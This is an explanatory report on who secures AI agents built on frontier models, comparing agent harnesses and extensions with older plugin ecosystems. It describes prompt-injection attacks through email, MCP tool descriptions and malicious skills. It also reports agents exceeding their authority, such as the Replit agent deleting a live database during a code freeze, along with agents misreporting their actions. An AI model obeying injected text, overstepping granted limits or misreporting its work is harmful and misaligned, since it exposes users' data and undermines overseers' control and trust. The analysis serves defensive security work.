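# Who secures the wrapper when third parties build agents on frontier models

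## What is the wrapper around a model, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running other programs, opening web pages and sending messages. The model alone only produces text. Everything around it that makes it an agent is the wrapper, which has three parts. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in its output and enforces limits on them. Extensions are third-party add-ons, such as a connector to a mail service. The configuration is the set of permissions, credentials and other settings that a user or administrator gives the agent. These parts often come from different organizations, so a firm that is careful with its own part can still have an agent that leaks data because of a flaw in someone else's.

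Definitions of "harness" vary. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a definition by LangChain, a maker of agent software, that covers the whole wrapper, meaning all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the program between a person and the model, and puts extensions outside the part of the system that the program can trust. The narrower sense is better for working out who is responsible, because whoever writes the program seldom writes the extensions or holds the passwords.

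### Five parties behind one agent

Suppose a bicycle parts shop with ten employees wants an agent to answer customer email. The shop pays an AI lab for access to a model and runs it in a harness that another group wrote (OpenClaw is a well-known open-source example). The shop's administrator finds an email tool by a third developer on a marketplace (a store or registry for extensions, such as ClawHub) and connects it to the support mailbox.

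This kind of dependence is normal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the big labs and the Chinese developers ran models of their own. In a few products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, one company is behind both the model and the harness. Businesses set up their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze, so HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and those businesses cannot inspect the model. Platforms for building agents generally offered customers guardrails as optional modules. The index relies on public documents and involved no testing, so a safeguard that appears to be missing may just be undocumented.

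For the shop, control divides roughly like this:

| Party | What it supplies | What it can do to prevent harm | What it usually cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The model | Train the model to resist hidden instructions; screen inputs and outputs | Which tools and accounts the shop connects |
| Harness maker | The program that runs the loop | Refuse or hold a requested action; confine programs; keep logs | What happens on an extension author's own server |
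| Extension author | The mail tool | Work with narrow access; validate requests; keep the tool secure | What else the agent can reach |
| Marketplace | Listings, sometimes updates | Vet, remove and warn | Extensions that users install from elsewhere |
| User or administrator | Settings, permissions, credentials | Choose extensions; limit mailbox and recipients; approve actions | How the model works inside; an author's later changes |

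The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI labs, uses a similar breakdown. It groups harness makers with tool providers, and adds the merchants and websites that agents deal with. It does not list marketplaces separately, although it describes directories of vetted tools as one defence.

### Following one message through the agent

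Harm can begin before any mail arrives. The shop's mail tool is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common connection standard that 20 of the 30 agents in the index supported. When the harness connects, it requests a list of tools and places the server's descriptions of them in the model's context, the text from which the model works. *Jumping the line* (Trail of Bits, 2025) pointed out that a server can therefore influence the model even if none of its tools is ever called. The marketplace could have rejected such a server, and the administrator could have picked another. The harness could withhold the descriptions until someone has reviewed them. The MCP specification instructs implementers to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to obtain the user's consent before any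 tool runs. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these rules, so enforcement is left to whoever writes the harness.

The shop also installs a skill, which is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. This one explains how the shop handles refunds. According to the format's documentation, Agent Skills, an agent reads only each skill's name and description at startup and reads the rest when a task matches. A line in the refund skill might forbid sending one customer's details to another, but that line would only be advice to the model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, class such guidance as text for the model to read, and note that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

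Now suppose an attacker sends the shop a message with a few hidden lines telling the agent to gather other customers' messages and include them in its answer. The harness calls the mail tool, the tool returns the text, and the text enters the model's context with everything else. This is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user. It works because the shop's instructions and the attacker's text reach the model in the same form, with nothing to reliably distinguish them.

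The lab can lower the odds that an injection succeeds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to recognize injection, monitors live traffic for attacks and pays outside testers to look for gaps, but says these measures together are no guarantee. In a submission to NIST, the US standards institute, Anthropic (2026) argued that the harness and the surrounding environment determine what an agent can do once something has gone wrong. The same injected message can do much more harm through an agent that can reach stored credentials than through one with narrow permissions. A lab has an interest in stressing the layers that others control, but the reasoning holds for the shop whichever lab it uses.

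The Frontier Model Forum describes a nearly identical mail attack and notes that it requires one agent to have private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. It suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. The rules on senders and recipients are weak for a support desk, because strangers have to be able to write in, and if the agent may reply to whoever wrote, the attacker is an approved recipient. The administrator's better option is to limit the agent's access, since an agent that can open only the current conversation and that customer's orders has little to leak.

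If the agent keeps its access to the inbox, the next control is the harness. The model's output might call for a search of the whole mailbox. Joshi treats every such output only as a request, and a permission layer in the harness determines whether the action runs. That layer can refuse the action, run it, or show a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to approve one action or one kind of access. In Anthropic's own apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The shop could let the agent read email freely but require approval before it sends anything, though this only helps if somebody reads the drafts.

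A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network and programs that software can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes this boundary from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Gertler and colleagues explain why neither can replace the other. A process inside an intact sandbox can still destroy files in its own workspace without authorization, and a cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has already escaped. In the shop, a sandbox would keep a script in the refund skill away from the payroll folder. It would not stop the leak by mail, because the agent's job is to send mail.

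Harness makers do not reliably get these checks right, even when they have written them down. Joshi wrote a 30-item checklist and applied it to Crewroom, a harness Joshi had built. Crewroom passed 11 items, failed 14 and was not tested on 5. Among other failures, it did not hide stored logins from every tool or mark outside text as data. One self-assessment cannot establish a failure rate for the field, though builders have little reason to rate their own work harshly.

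Finally, the mail tool sends the reply, using the mailbox credential that the administrator supplied. The administrator can limit the tool to narrow access only if the extension's author built it to work that way. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a case in which users gave blanket access to an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. No check limited that access to particular repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

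Agents can also fail without an attacker. In one example from Anthropic's submission, a user wants an agent to delete mail that is both from the last month and from a certain person, but the agent deletes everything that meets either condition. In another, an agent without mail access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation, so blocking one tool may not stop an agent from getting the same result with another. Asking the user to confirm irreversible actions would help with the deleted mail. The calendar case is harder to prevent because the user had granted the access that the agent used.

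### Why an extension is more than plugin code

An ordinary plugin is code, so a reviewer can in principle read it and work out what it will do. An agent extension also contains plain language that steers the model: the descriptions of its tools, the instructions in a skill, and the text its tools return. Anthropic therefore counts a compromised tool as both a code risk and an injection risk. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill can use natural language alone to direct an agent to do harm, which a code-only scanner will miss.

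This lets one extension use another's access. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. No check prevented text from one server from influencing calls to the other. The malicious server had provided a harmless description at installation and replaced it later, which did not require new approval.

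The access that skills get is also a problem. Liu and colleagues write that a skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions, and that users approve a skill as a whole without reviewing what it can do. They use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what the skill does. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that OpenClaw's harness loads skill text into the model's context as trusted instructions. Broad access is older than agents. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, code editor add-ons and npm packages also run with full access, while browser extensions run in a sandbox. Agents add a model that reads an extension's text and can then act on it with every other tool available to it.

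An extension can also become harmful after people have approved and installed it, through a malicious update. The usual precaution is pinning, which keeps an installation on one reviewed version. Pinning works for software on the shop's own computer. But if the mail tool runs on its author's server, the author can change its behaviour at any time, and Anthropic notes that the agent cannot detect the change.

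### A test for whether a control reduced harm

All five parties can point to controls, and activity such as prompts shown, flaws reported and extensions removed is easy to count. Showing that a control reduced harm is harder, because it requires measuring an outcome before and after the control took effect. The figures also need a comparison group without the control, or at least a denominator such as the number of users, because a growing platform produces more of everything. Someone also has to check for displacement, where attackers switch to another route after a control closes the first.

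The best outcome to measure is realized harm, meaning damage suffered by a real party. Many studies of agents instead report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate is calculated over a known number of attacks and can show that a defence works against them, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers try or predict what they will try next. The rates are also hard to compare because, according to Anthropic, companies test their own systems by their own methods, with no independent verification.

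Counts without a denominator can overstate or understate risk. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between the end of January and mid-April 2026: 73 in a first coordinated audit, 150 more by the end of February and 247 after that. They link the last wave to a maturing disclosure process and a wider group of researchers, so the rise is not evidence that the software was becoming more dangerous. Liu and colleagues' analysis left out about 17 percent of the skills they first collected, because those skills had disappeared from their repositories. Malicious skills are probably over-represented among the missing ones, which would make the remaining sample look safer than the market had been.

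An invented marketplace shows how a count of blocked extensions goes wrong. It introduces an automatic scanner at the start of its second year.

| | Year 1, no scanner | Year 2, scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious extensions submitted | 500 | 1,500 |
| Blocked | 200 | 900 |
| Let through | 300 | 600 |
| Users | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Users who lost data through a listed extension | 1,000 | 1,600 |

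The marketplace blocked four and a half times as many malicious extensions, but twice as many got through and 600 more people lost data. The share of users who lost data still fell, from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. If a similar marketplace without a scanner saw the same fall, something other than the scanner probably caused it, perhaps a harness update that reached the users of both.

If the other marketplace stayed at 1 percent, the scanner appears to have protected 0.2 percent of users, or 400 people. But attackers can also send users a direct link to an extension outside the store. Suppose losses by that route did not rise among the other marketplace's users over the same year, but rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent among users of the marketplace with the scanner. Total losses there would be 1.1 percent in both years. Its users would be no safer, because attackers had switched routes, although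 the count of blocked extensions would still be 900.

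## Where did failures concentrate in older plugin ecosystems?

Websites, browsers and editors ran third-party code long before agents did. Failures on these older platforms can start in the platform core, which the platform's own developers maintain, in an extension, or in user upkeep. User upkeep is the work left to whoever runs the installation, such as installing updates and choosing decent passwords. The records of WordPress, Chrome and Visual Studio Code (VS Code) all point to extensions, though the headline numbers overstate how clear the pattern is.

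### WordPress: thousands of plugin flaws, six in the core

WordPress is free software for running websites. Its core handles pages and user accounts, plugins add functions such as shops and contact forms, and themes change how a site looks. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) lists 11,334 new vulnerabilities for 2025, 42 percent more than in 2024. Plugins accounted for 91 percent and themes for 9 percent. The core had six, all low priority.

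Patchstack sells protection against plugin flaws, so it benefits from reporting a large total. It judged only 36 percent of the flaws serious enough to need one of its protection rules, and 17 percent likely to attract automated mass attacks. That still leaves 4,124 serious flaws, and Patchstack's bias is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between plugins and core.

Wordfence, which also sells WordPress security, argues that more flaws need not mean more hacked sites. Its *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) links the rising count to bug bounty programs, which pay researchers for the flaws they find. The company's quarterly figures give some support to this argument. The table covers Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and the next two Wordfence reports.

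| Quarter | New flaws published | Password-guessing attacks blocked | Sites infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1,857 | 19.2 billion | 495,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 2,213 | 13.8 billion | 467,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 2,738 | 16.0 billion | 474,000 |

New flaws rose by 47 percent over the quarters in the table, while infected sites fell by 4 percent. Just before that, between the second and third quarters of 2025, both had dropped sharply. Based on the percentage changes, I estimate that the second quarter had about 2,750 new flaws and 640,000 infected sites. The first quarter of 2026 had almost the same number of new flaws but about 25 percent fewer infected sites. This comparison is rough because the number of sites Wordfence monitors may have changed, but the flaw count looks like a poor guide to actual harm.

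An infection total also doesn't distinguish bad plugins from bad upkeep. Some attackers get in by guessing passwords, and in the first quarter of 2026 Wordfence blocked 16.0 billion password-guessing attempts, compared with 9.1 billion attacks of the kind its firewall stops.

There seems to be no public count of sites hacked through a plugin whose fix was available but not installed. The closest evidence is Patchstack's list of the ten flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025. Six dated from 2023 or 2024, and Patchstack saw the attempts on customers' sites that still had the old plugin versions. So some owners leave known flaws unpatched for a year or more. But Patchstack blocked these attacks, and its customers may feel less need to update than other owners because they pay for protection.

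Prompt updating would not have protected everyone either, because for 46 percent of the flaws, the plugin's developer had no fix ready when the flaw became public. Site owners using those plugins could only switch them off or put some other defence in front of them until a fix arrived. Even when a fix exists, checking for updates once a week is far too slow. For the most heavily exploited flaws, Patchstack found a median of five hours between disclosure and the first attack, giving more weight to flaws that drew more attacks.

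### Chrome: hostile authors and careless ones

Chrome extensions are small programs that change how the browser works, for example by blocking ads or checking grammar. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) sorts the extensions with known problems in Google's marketplace into three groups.

| Known problem | Extensions | Users, summed over extensions | How the problem came to light |
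|---|---|---|---|
| Contained malware | 10,426 | 280 million | Google removed them, 2020 to 2023 |
| Broke store policy | 15,404 | 63.3 million | Google removed them, 2020 to 2023 |
| Vulnerable to attack | 184 | 2.9 million | A code-analysis tool flagged them in March 2021 |

The tool searched for only one family of flaws, in the messages that web pages and extensions send each other, so these figures don't show that there were 57 malicious extensions for every vulnerable one. It flagged little more than one in a thousand of the extensions then in the store. gHacks' *27 Out of 100 Chrome Extensions Insecure* describes an older, more thorough review in which Nicholas Carlini, Adrienne Porter Felt and Prateek Saxena examined 50 popular and 50 random extensions. They found 51 flaws in 27 of them, and seven of the 27 had more than 300,000 users each.

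The Chrome study shows clearly that developers of malicious extensions behave differently from developers of vulnerable ones. Thirty developers had more than 100 malicious extensions each, or at least 3,000 in total, and Google removed 1,041 from a single developer. Developers who had published any malicious extensions had published almost five on average. The developers of vulnerable extensions were no more likely than ordinary developers to publish malware, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that they meant well and made mistakes. Developers whose extensions broke store policy are harder to classify, since some corrected the violation and resubmitted the extension.

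Vulnerable code came from far more developers than malware did. The researchers found that 39,093 extensions, or 31.5 percent of the store, included at least one JavaScript library (ready-made code that developers copy into their programs) with a known vulnerability. These extensions came from 32,144 different developers. Google could in principle remove a lot of malware by watching a few dozen accounts, but it has no similar shortcut for outdated libraries. The figure is a better measure of neglect than of danger, because an attacker often cannot reach the flawed part of a library through the extension that includes it.

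Users can do little about this neglect. Chrome installs extension updates automatically, but almost 60 percent of the extensions in the store had never had one. At least 78 of the 184 vulnerable extensions were still available and unfixed two years later. Developers who do release updates often don't update the libraries, and 21 percent of the extensions updated in 2022 or later had a vulnerable one. New extensions can also start with old flaws. Between 2020 and 2023, developers made 816 extensions with Extensionizr, a free tool that generates the skeleton of an extension, although nobody had updated the tool since 2017 and the libraries it offered had known vulnerabilities.

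The study did not cover flaws in the browser itself, so it doesn't show whether Chrome's core or its extensions hurt more people, but it attributes most of the maintenance problem to extension developers.

### VS Code: extensions with the editor's full access

According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and change files on the machine, connect to the internet and start other programs. Chrome is stricter. An extension usually has to declare the sites it works on, and Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* explains that the browser shows these to the user in a permission request. When a user first installs something from a publisher, VS Code asks the broader question of whether they trust that publisher.

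Even a colour theme can get this access. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, October 2026) reported two malicious themes with thousands of installs across Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX, an independent marketplace for other editors built on VS Code. A theme only has to change how the editor looks, but its package can include code, and the editor runs that code like any other extension's.

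Boychenko linked the themes to GlassWorm, a campaign that had begun a year earlier. Truesec's *GlassWorm* (2025) counted seven Open VSX extensions that attackers compromised on 17 October 2025, with 35,800 downloads in total. The malware stole developers' credentials and targeted cryptocurrency wallets. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) traced the problem to publishing tokens, the credentials that let a developer upload new versions to Open VSX, which the foundation runs. Developers had leaked some tokens by mistake, and attackers had not broken into the marketplace itself. The Open VSX team said that bots had inflated the download count and that it had contained the incident by 21 October, SecurityWeek reported. The number of victims is therefore uncertain, and given the 2026 themes, the team can only have contained the first wave.

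Other attackers impersonate known authors. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) described 77 counterfeit extensions that all contacted the same domain. Nineteen of them collected details identifying the victim's code repositories and build systems.

The most damaging case on record involved a genuine extension and a very short exposure. Nx Console is an extension for managing software projects, with more than 2.2 million installs by StepSecurity's count. On 18 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious update to it. Jack Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, an account by the team that makes the extension, traced the attack through four failures:

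- An attacker had slipped malicious versions into a family of widely used packages called TanStack, and an Nx contributor installed one of them a week before the attack.
- The contributor's project had a setting that should have refused any package less than seven days old, and this one was 77 minutes old. The project used a version of the installer that did not support the setting and ignored it without warning.
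- The contributor's login token for GitHub was readable by any program on the machine. The malware was using it within 74 seconds.
- One contributor could publish Nx Console without anyone else's approval. The team had already required a second person for its main products but had overlooked this one.

The malicious version passed Microsoft's automated checks. It stayed up for about 17 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and 36 on Open VSX, until a maintainer noticed a routine email about a release nobody had planned. Microsoft counted 28 installs. The Nx team's data showed about 6,000 activations, and Hsu suggests the install figure may leave out existing users whose editors updated automatically.

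One affected machine belonged to an employee of GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) attributed the breach to a poisoned VS Code extension and described the attacker's claim to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories as broadly consistent with the company's findings. GitHub later replaced the key it uses to sign its server software, so customers who run that software also had to act. GitHub did not name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identified it as the malicious Nx Console version. The scale of the damage came from what one of those machines could access, which an install count of 28, or even 6,000, does not measure.

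On 29 October 2026 the marketplace itself was the weak point. For about 11 hours, the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor built on VS Code, offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that did not come from Anthropic. Cursor's *Security notice — malicious version of Anthropic.claude-code (2.1.313)* puts the number of affected users at 5,000 at most. The malicious code tried to open a lasting back door, but errors in the code would make this step fail on most machines. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. The attack endangered users who had chosen a reputable author and installed the latest version promptly.

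None of these attacks depended on a flaw in the editor or on users neglecting their updates. In the Nx case, automatic updates probably spread the malware, whereas the problem on WordPress is that owners update too slowly.

### Why the extension layer fails

The usual explanation has three parts. A platform's core has a well-funded team and many outside researchers examining it. Extensions come from thousands of small authors, most of whom have little money or time for security. And an extension inherits much of the platform's access, so a small author's mistake can do as much damage as a mistake in the core.

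The Chrome figures fit the point about small authors. About 64 percent of extensions had fewer than 100 users, and only 0.27 percent had more than a million. Extensions that had never been updated averaged about 2,000 users, compared with about 31,000 for the rest. An author with 60 users and no income from them is unlikely to do regular security work.

But money does not guarantee safe code. Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023) describes flaws that exposed users' local files in two extensions built by Microsoft. One of them, a viewer for the results of code-checking tools, let content in a results file run as code. Paid WordPress plugins do not look safer than free ones either. Patchstack found three times as many known exploited flaws in paid plugins and themes as in free ones, and suggests that outside researchers check paid ones less because they cannot easily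 get the code. Patchstack also searched for flaws in paid products that year, which probably raised the number. The WordPress core gets plenty of both funding and scrutiny, and scrutiny may matter at least as much as funding.

Inherited access is the best supported of the three. It explains why a project-management add-on could lead to the loss of GitHub's internal code. Platforms can also change it more directly than the other two, as Chrome tried to do with Manifest V3, its newer set of rules for extensions. But declared permissions help only if developers request little access. In the Chrome study, access to every website was the most common site permission even among extensions with no known problem.

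### Are there just more plugins?

The large number of WordPress plugins helps explain why they had more reported flaws in total than the core in 2025, since the average plugin had far fewer. Patchstack's 91 percent comes to about 10,300 plugin flaws that year, and Swif, another security vendor, puts the number of free plugins in the official directory at nearly 60,000. That is roughly one flaw for every six free plugins, compared with six flaws in the core. The true rate per plugin is lower still, because Patchstack's count includes paid plugins and Swif's does not.

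This is little comfort to a site owner, who has one core and many plugins. At that rate, a site with 20 plugins typical of the directory would have about 3.4 new plugin flaws a year, compared with six in the core. But the six core flaws were all minor, whereas 36 percent of flaws overall were serious, so the site would face about 1.2 serious plugin flaws a year and no serious core flaws. Real sites will differ, since owners mostly choose popular plugins, which researchers examine more closely.

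Flaws per line of code would be a fairer test of quality, because most plugins are much smaller than the core, but there seem to be no good figures for that. The Chrome data are closer to a rate per installation. Extensions with a vulnerable library had almost 500 million users in total, out of about 1.6 billion for the whole store. That is roughly 30 percent, almost the same as the 31.5 percent of extensions that had such a library. The share of users would be much lower if the problem were mainly in obscure extensions, so choosing popular ones does not seem to protect people from vulnerable libraries.

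The objection therefore weakens the claim that plugin authors write worse code, which these figures cannot establish. It does much less to weaken the claim that most of the risk to users comes from extensions. The number of extensions is part of that risk, because each one adds another author whose mistake or stolen password may be enough to compromise users.

### What this predicts for agents

If agents follow the same course, most of their flaws will be in extensions, and most of those will come from careless developers. The largest losses may instead come through popular, actively maintained extensions. The worst one on VS Code came through such an extension after an attacker stole a contributor's credentials, and a popular MCP server or skill would be an equally attractive target. The editor and agent ecosystems already overlap. StepSecurity found that the Nx malware searched for Claude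 Code's configuration files, and the tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace was itself an agent.

The prediction about the core is less certain. A few large labs supply most of the models, much like the well-funded core of an older platform, but many harnesses are young and have no record comparable to the WordPress core's six minor flaws in a year. A burst of auditing accounts for many of OpenClaw's 470 advisories, but for now it would be unwise to treat the harness as the safe part.

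A more serious limit of the analogy is the model itself. On the older platforms, an attacker needed a flawed extension, a hostile author, a stolen credential or a careless user. An agent can do harm even when all its extensions are sound. After a prompt injection, the bicycle shop's mail tool could leak customers' details while working as its author intended. The tool would not appear in a count of vulnerable extensions, and updating it would not help.

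The vulnerable Chrome extensions come closest to this, because a web page could send them a message that made them misuse their access. Developers could fix that by checking who sent the message and what it asked for, but a model has no equally dependable check.

This makes security depend more on limits to what the agent can do, and these limits have gaps. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* lists several for the editor's own agent features. The sandbox covers supported processes but not every tool. A rule that requires approval before the agent edits a sensitive file does not stop it from reading that file, and some automatic approval modes can bypass the rule.

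## Where have AI agents failed so far?

In the largest public count of agent flaws so far, the harness accounts for about 91 percent of the security advisories against OpenClaw. This is almost the opposite of older platforms, where most flaws are in extensions. Plugins, for example, accounted for 91 percent of new WordPress flaws in 2025. Catalogues of actual incidents show a different pattern again, because much of the damage they record involved no attacker. A large part of the disagreement comes from how people collected the records.

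### OpenClaw: flaws in the harness

A security advisory is a notice describing a software flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted OpenClaw's 470 advisories from early 2026 by the layer containing the flaw.

| Layer | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input | Receives messages from chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
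| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confines programs in a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin and skill distribution | Installs and loads extensions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text the model works from | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | Runs commands on the user's machine | 3 | 0.6% |
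| Model interface | Connects to the lab's model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | Carries messages from one agent to another | 1 | 0.2% |

Every row except extension, context window and model interface is harness code. Harness code accounts for 429 advisories, or 91.3 percent, while the context window and model interface together account for 2.8 percent.

Many of the flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. An administrator can give OpenClaw a list of people whose messages it should act on. On Nextcloud Talk, a messaging service, each account has a permanent ID and a display name that its owner can change, and OpenClaw accepted either as proof of identity. The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw with usernames. In a February snapshot of the advisories, 13 of the 35 flaws in the chat adapters came from relying on changeable names. The project's tests checked whether matching by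 name worked, but not whether it was safe. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the lack of a shared identity check, which left each adapter's developer to decide which field to trust.

The 6 percent for extensions isn't comparable with the WordPress figure. Patchstack counted flaws across all WordPress plugins, whereas these advisories cover OpenClaw's own repository and would rarely include a flaw in someone else's skill. They may not include malicious skills either. The paper's main example, a fake finance tool on ClawHub that directed users to install malware, became known through an ordinary issue report.

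The line between core and extension can also move, and OpenClaw's developers have since shifted some functions from the core into plugins. If all the chat adapters had been plugins from the start, extensions would have accounted for 31 percent of the advisories, with the same faulty code. Few of the advisories involve prompt injection, partly because OpenClaw's security policy puts it out of scope unless it also gets past a security boundary. Maintainers may therefore close a report of injection alone without publishing anything.

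Even when valid, these advisories show only that an attack was possible. OpenClaw says it had received 1,309 reports by 30 April, of which its maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It says they rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical, though the project has an interest in dismissing reports. The published total reached 602 by 15 May, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). Radical Notion, a vulnerability tracker, lists 680 OpenClaw flaws with an official identifier. Forty have a public exploit, and none is in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

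Attackers have still targeted OpenClaw. When Pillar Security set up a decoy OpenClaw gateway, exploitation attempts began within minutes or hours, according to SecurityBrief UK. The attackers went for the gateway's programming interface rather than the chatbot. Censys, which scans the internet, saw the number of publicly reachable installations rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* describes a broader wave of attacks, although Flare is a security vendor and attempts against decoys have no victims. Attackers need no software flaw to break into an agent left open to the internet without a password, so CISA's catalogue would miss such break-ins.

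### ROGUE-AI: accidents in practice, injection in demonstrations

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) started from incidents instead of flaws. They built ROGUE-AI, a system of AI agents that finds reports of agent failures and recreates them as experiments. Six rounds of web searches found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Checks against more detailed sources led to corrections in 76 records and contradicted two. In one of the two, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

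The team kept 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. It left out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where a malicious owner got what they wanted from the agent. Eighty-nine were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on a shipped product, and 76 of those were prompt injection. Another 72 had caused harm in the wild, of which 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. The remaining incidents came from vendors' evaluations (28) and threat reports about attack campaigns (10).

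The most common cause of harm in real-world use was a wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or payment amount, with 23 incidents. Unchecked authority was second, with 21 incidents in which the agent did roughly what the user wanted but took a high-impact step that would normally need someone's approval. For example, coding agents published internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' accounts. In another incident, an OpenClaw assistant condensed its working context, lost the instruction to only suggest deletions, and deleted more than 200 emails.

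AI models assigned these labels. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched for 66 incidents on whether there was an attacker, but for only 55 on the cause. The finding that attackers were rare is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking of causes.

Wang and colleagues do not say which supplier was at fault, but narrower credentials or an approval step could probably have prevented many of these failures. The extensions involved may have worked correctly.

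### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the agent. He had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission, and a code freeze was in effect, meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent also wrote that it could not undo the deletion, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

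The freeze was an instruction to the model, like the line in the bicycle shop's refund skill, and evidently no check in the harness enforced it. The agent also had credentials for the live database. Either weakness could explain the loss, and a news story is not enough evidence to tell whether removing just one of them would have prevented it.

Wang and colleagues tested one explanation, that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. For each model, they estimated the effect of a hazard as a difference between two probabilities:

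effect = P(harm when the hazard is present) − P(harm when the hazard is absent)

In the reconstruction, the agent has to fix a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. The matched control keeps the same task and freeze, but its tests use a temporary database. Code then checks whether the records survived, because agents often misreport what they have done.

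The five models wiped the records in about half of their sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied a lot by model, and GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeat sessions. The researchers also ran the task three times in each of two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither agent deleted the records, and both asked for permission because of the freeze. The experiment supports the idea that the shared database was a cause, but it doesn't show that current products would repeat the mistake. It is also a reconstruction, and the deletion in the original session may have come about differently.

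The team built 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents. Each of the five models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1 percent of control sessions. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the models and omits three rarer causes, which together account for eight replications.

| Cause | Replications | Harm with the hazard | Harm in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
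| Untrusted component: a malicious tool or package, or one that changed after approval | 13 | 49–73% | 0% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29–44% | 0–3% |
| Goal overreach: the agent left its assigned scope | 9 | 21–45% | 0% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17–21% | 0% |
| Instruction disregard: the agent broke an explicit rule | 8 | 0–30% | 0% |
| Untrusted instruction, as in prompt injection | 43 | 0–28% | 0–1% |

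The high rate for untrusted components applies to people who have already installed one. It doesn't measure how often people install them, and these components could have caused at most nine of the 72 real-world incidents. Some of them also do harm as soon as the agent calls them, whatever the model does next. The result is still consistent with the history of extensions on older platforms.

The low rate for untrusted instructions is partly due to models resisting known attacks. Twelve replications rebuilt published injection exploits, and the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, although the injected text reached the model in most of the sessions with logs. Five of the eight exploits that the team reran worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. But vendors have had time to train against these public attacks, and a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until one version works.

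Wang and colleagues stress that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection on all five models. That comparison leaves out malicious components, which let an attacker supply the tool as well as the text. When every kind of attack is counted, the models caused harm about as often with an attacker (13 to 37 percent of sessions) as without one (20 to 31 percent).

The paper also reports that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89 percent of its replications. A replication counted as a success if even one session caused harm, and 23 of the successes came only when the team used older or weaker models. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 percent.

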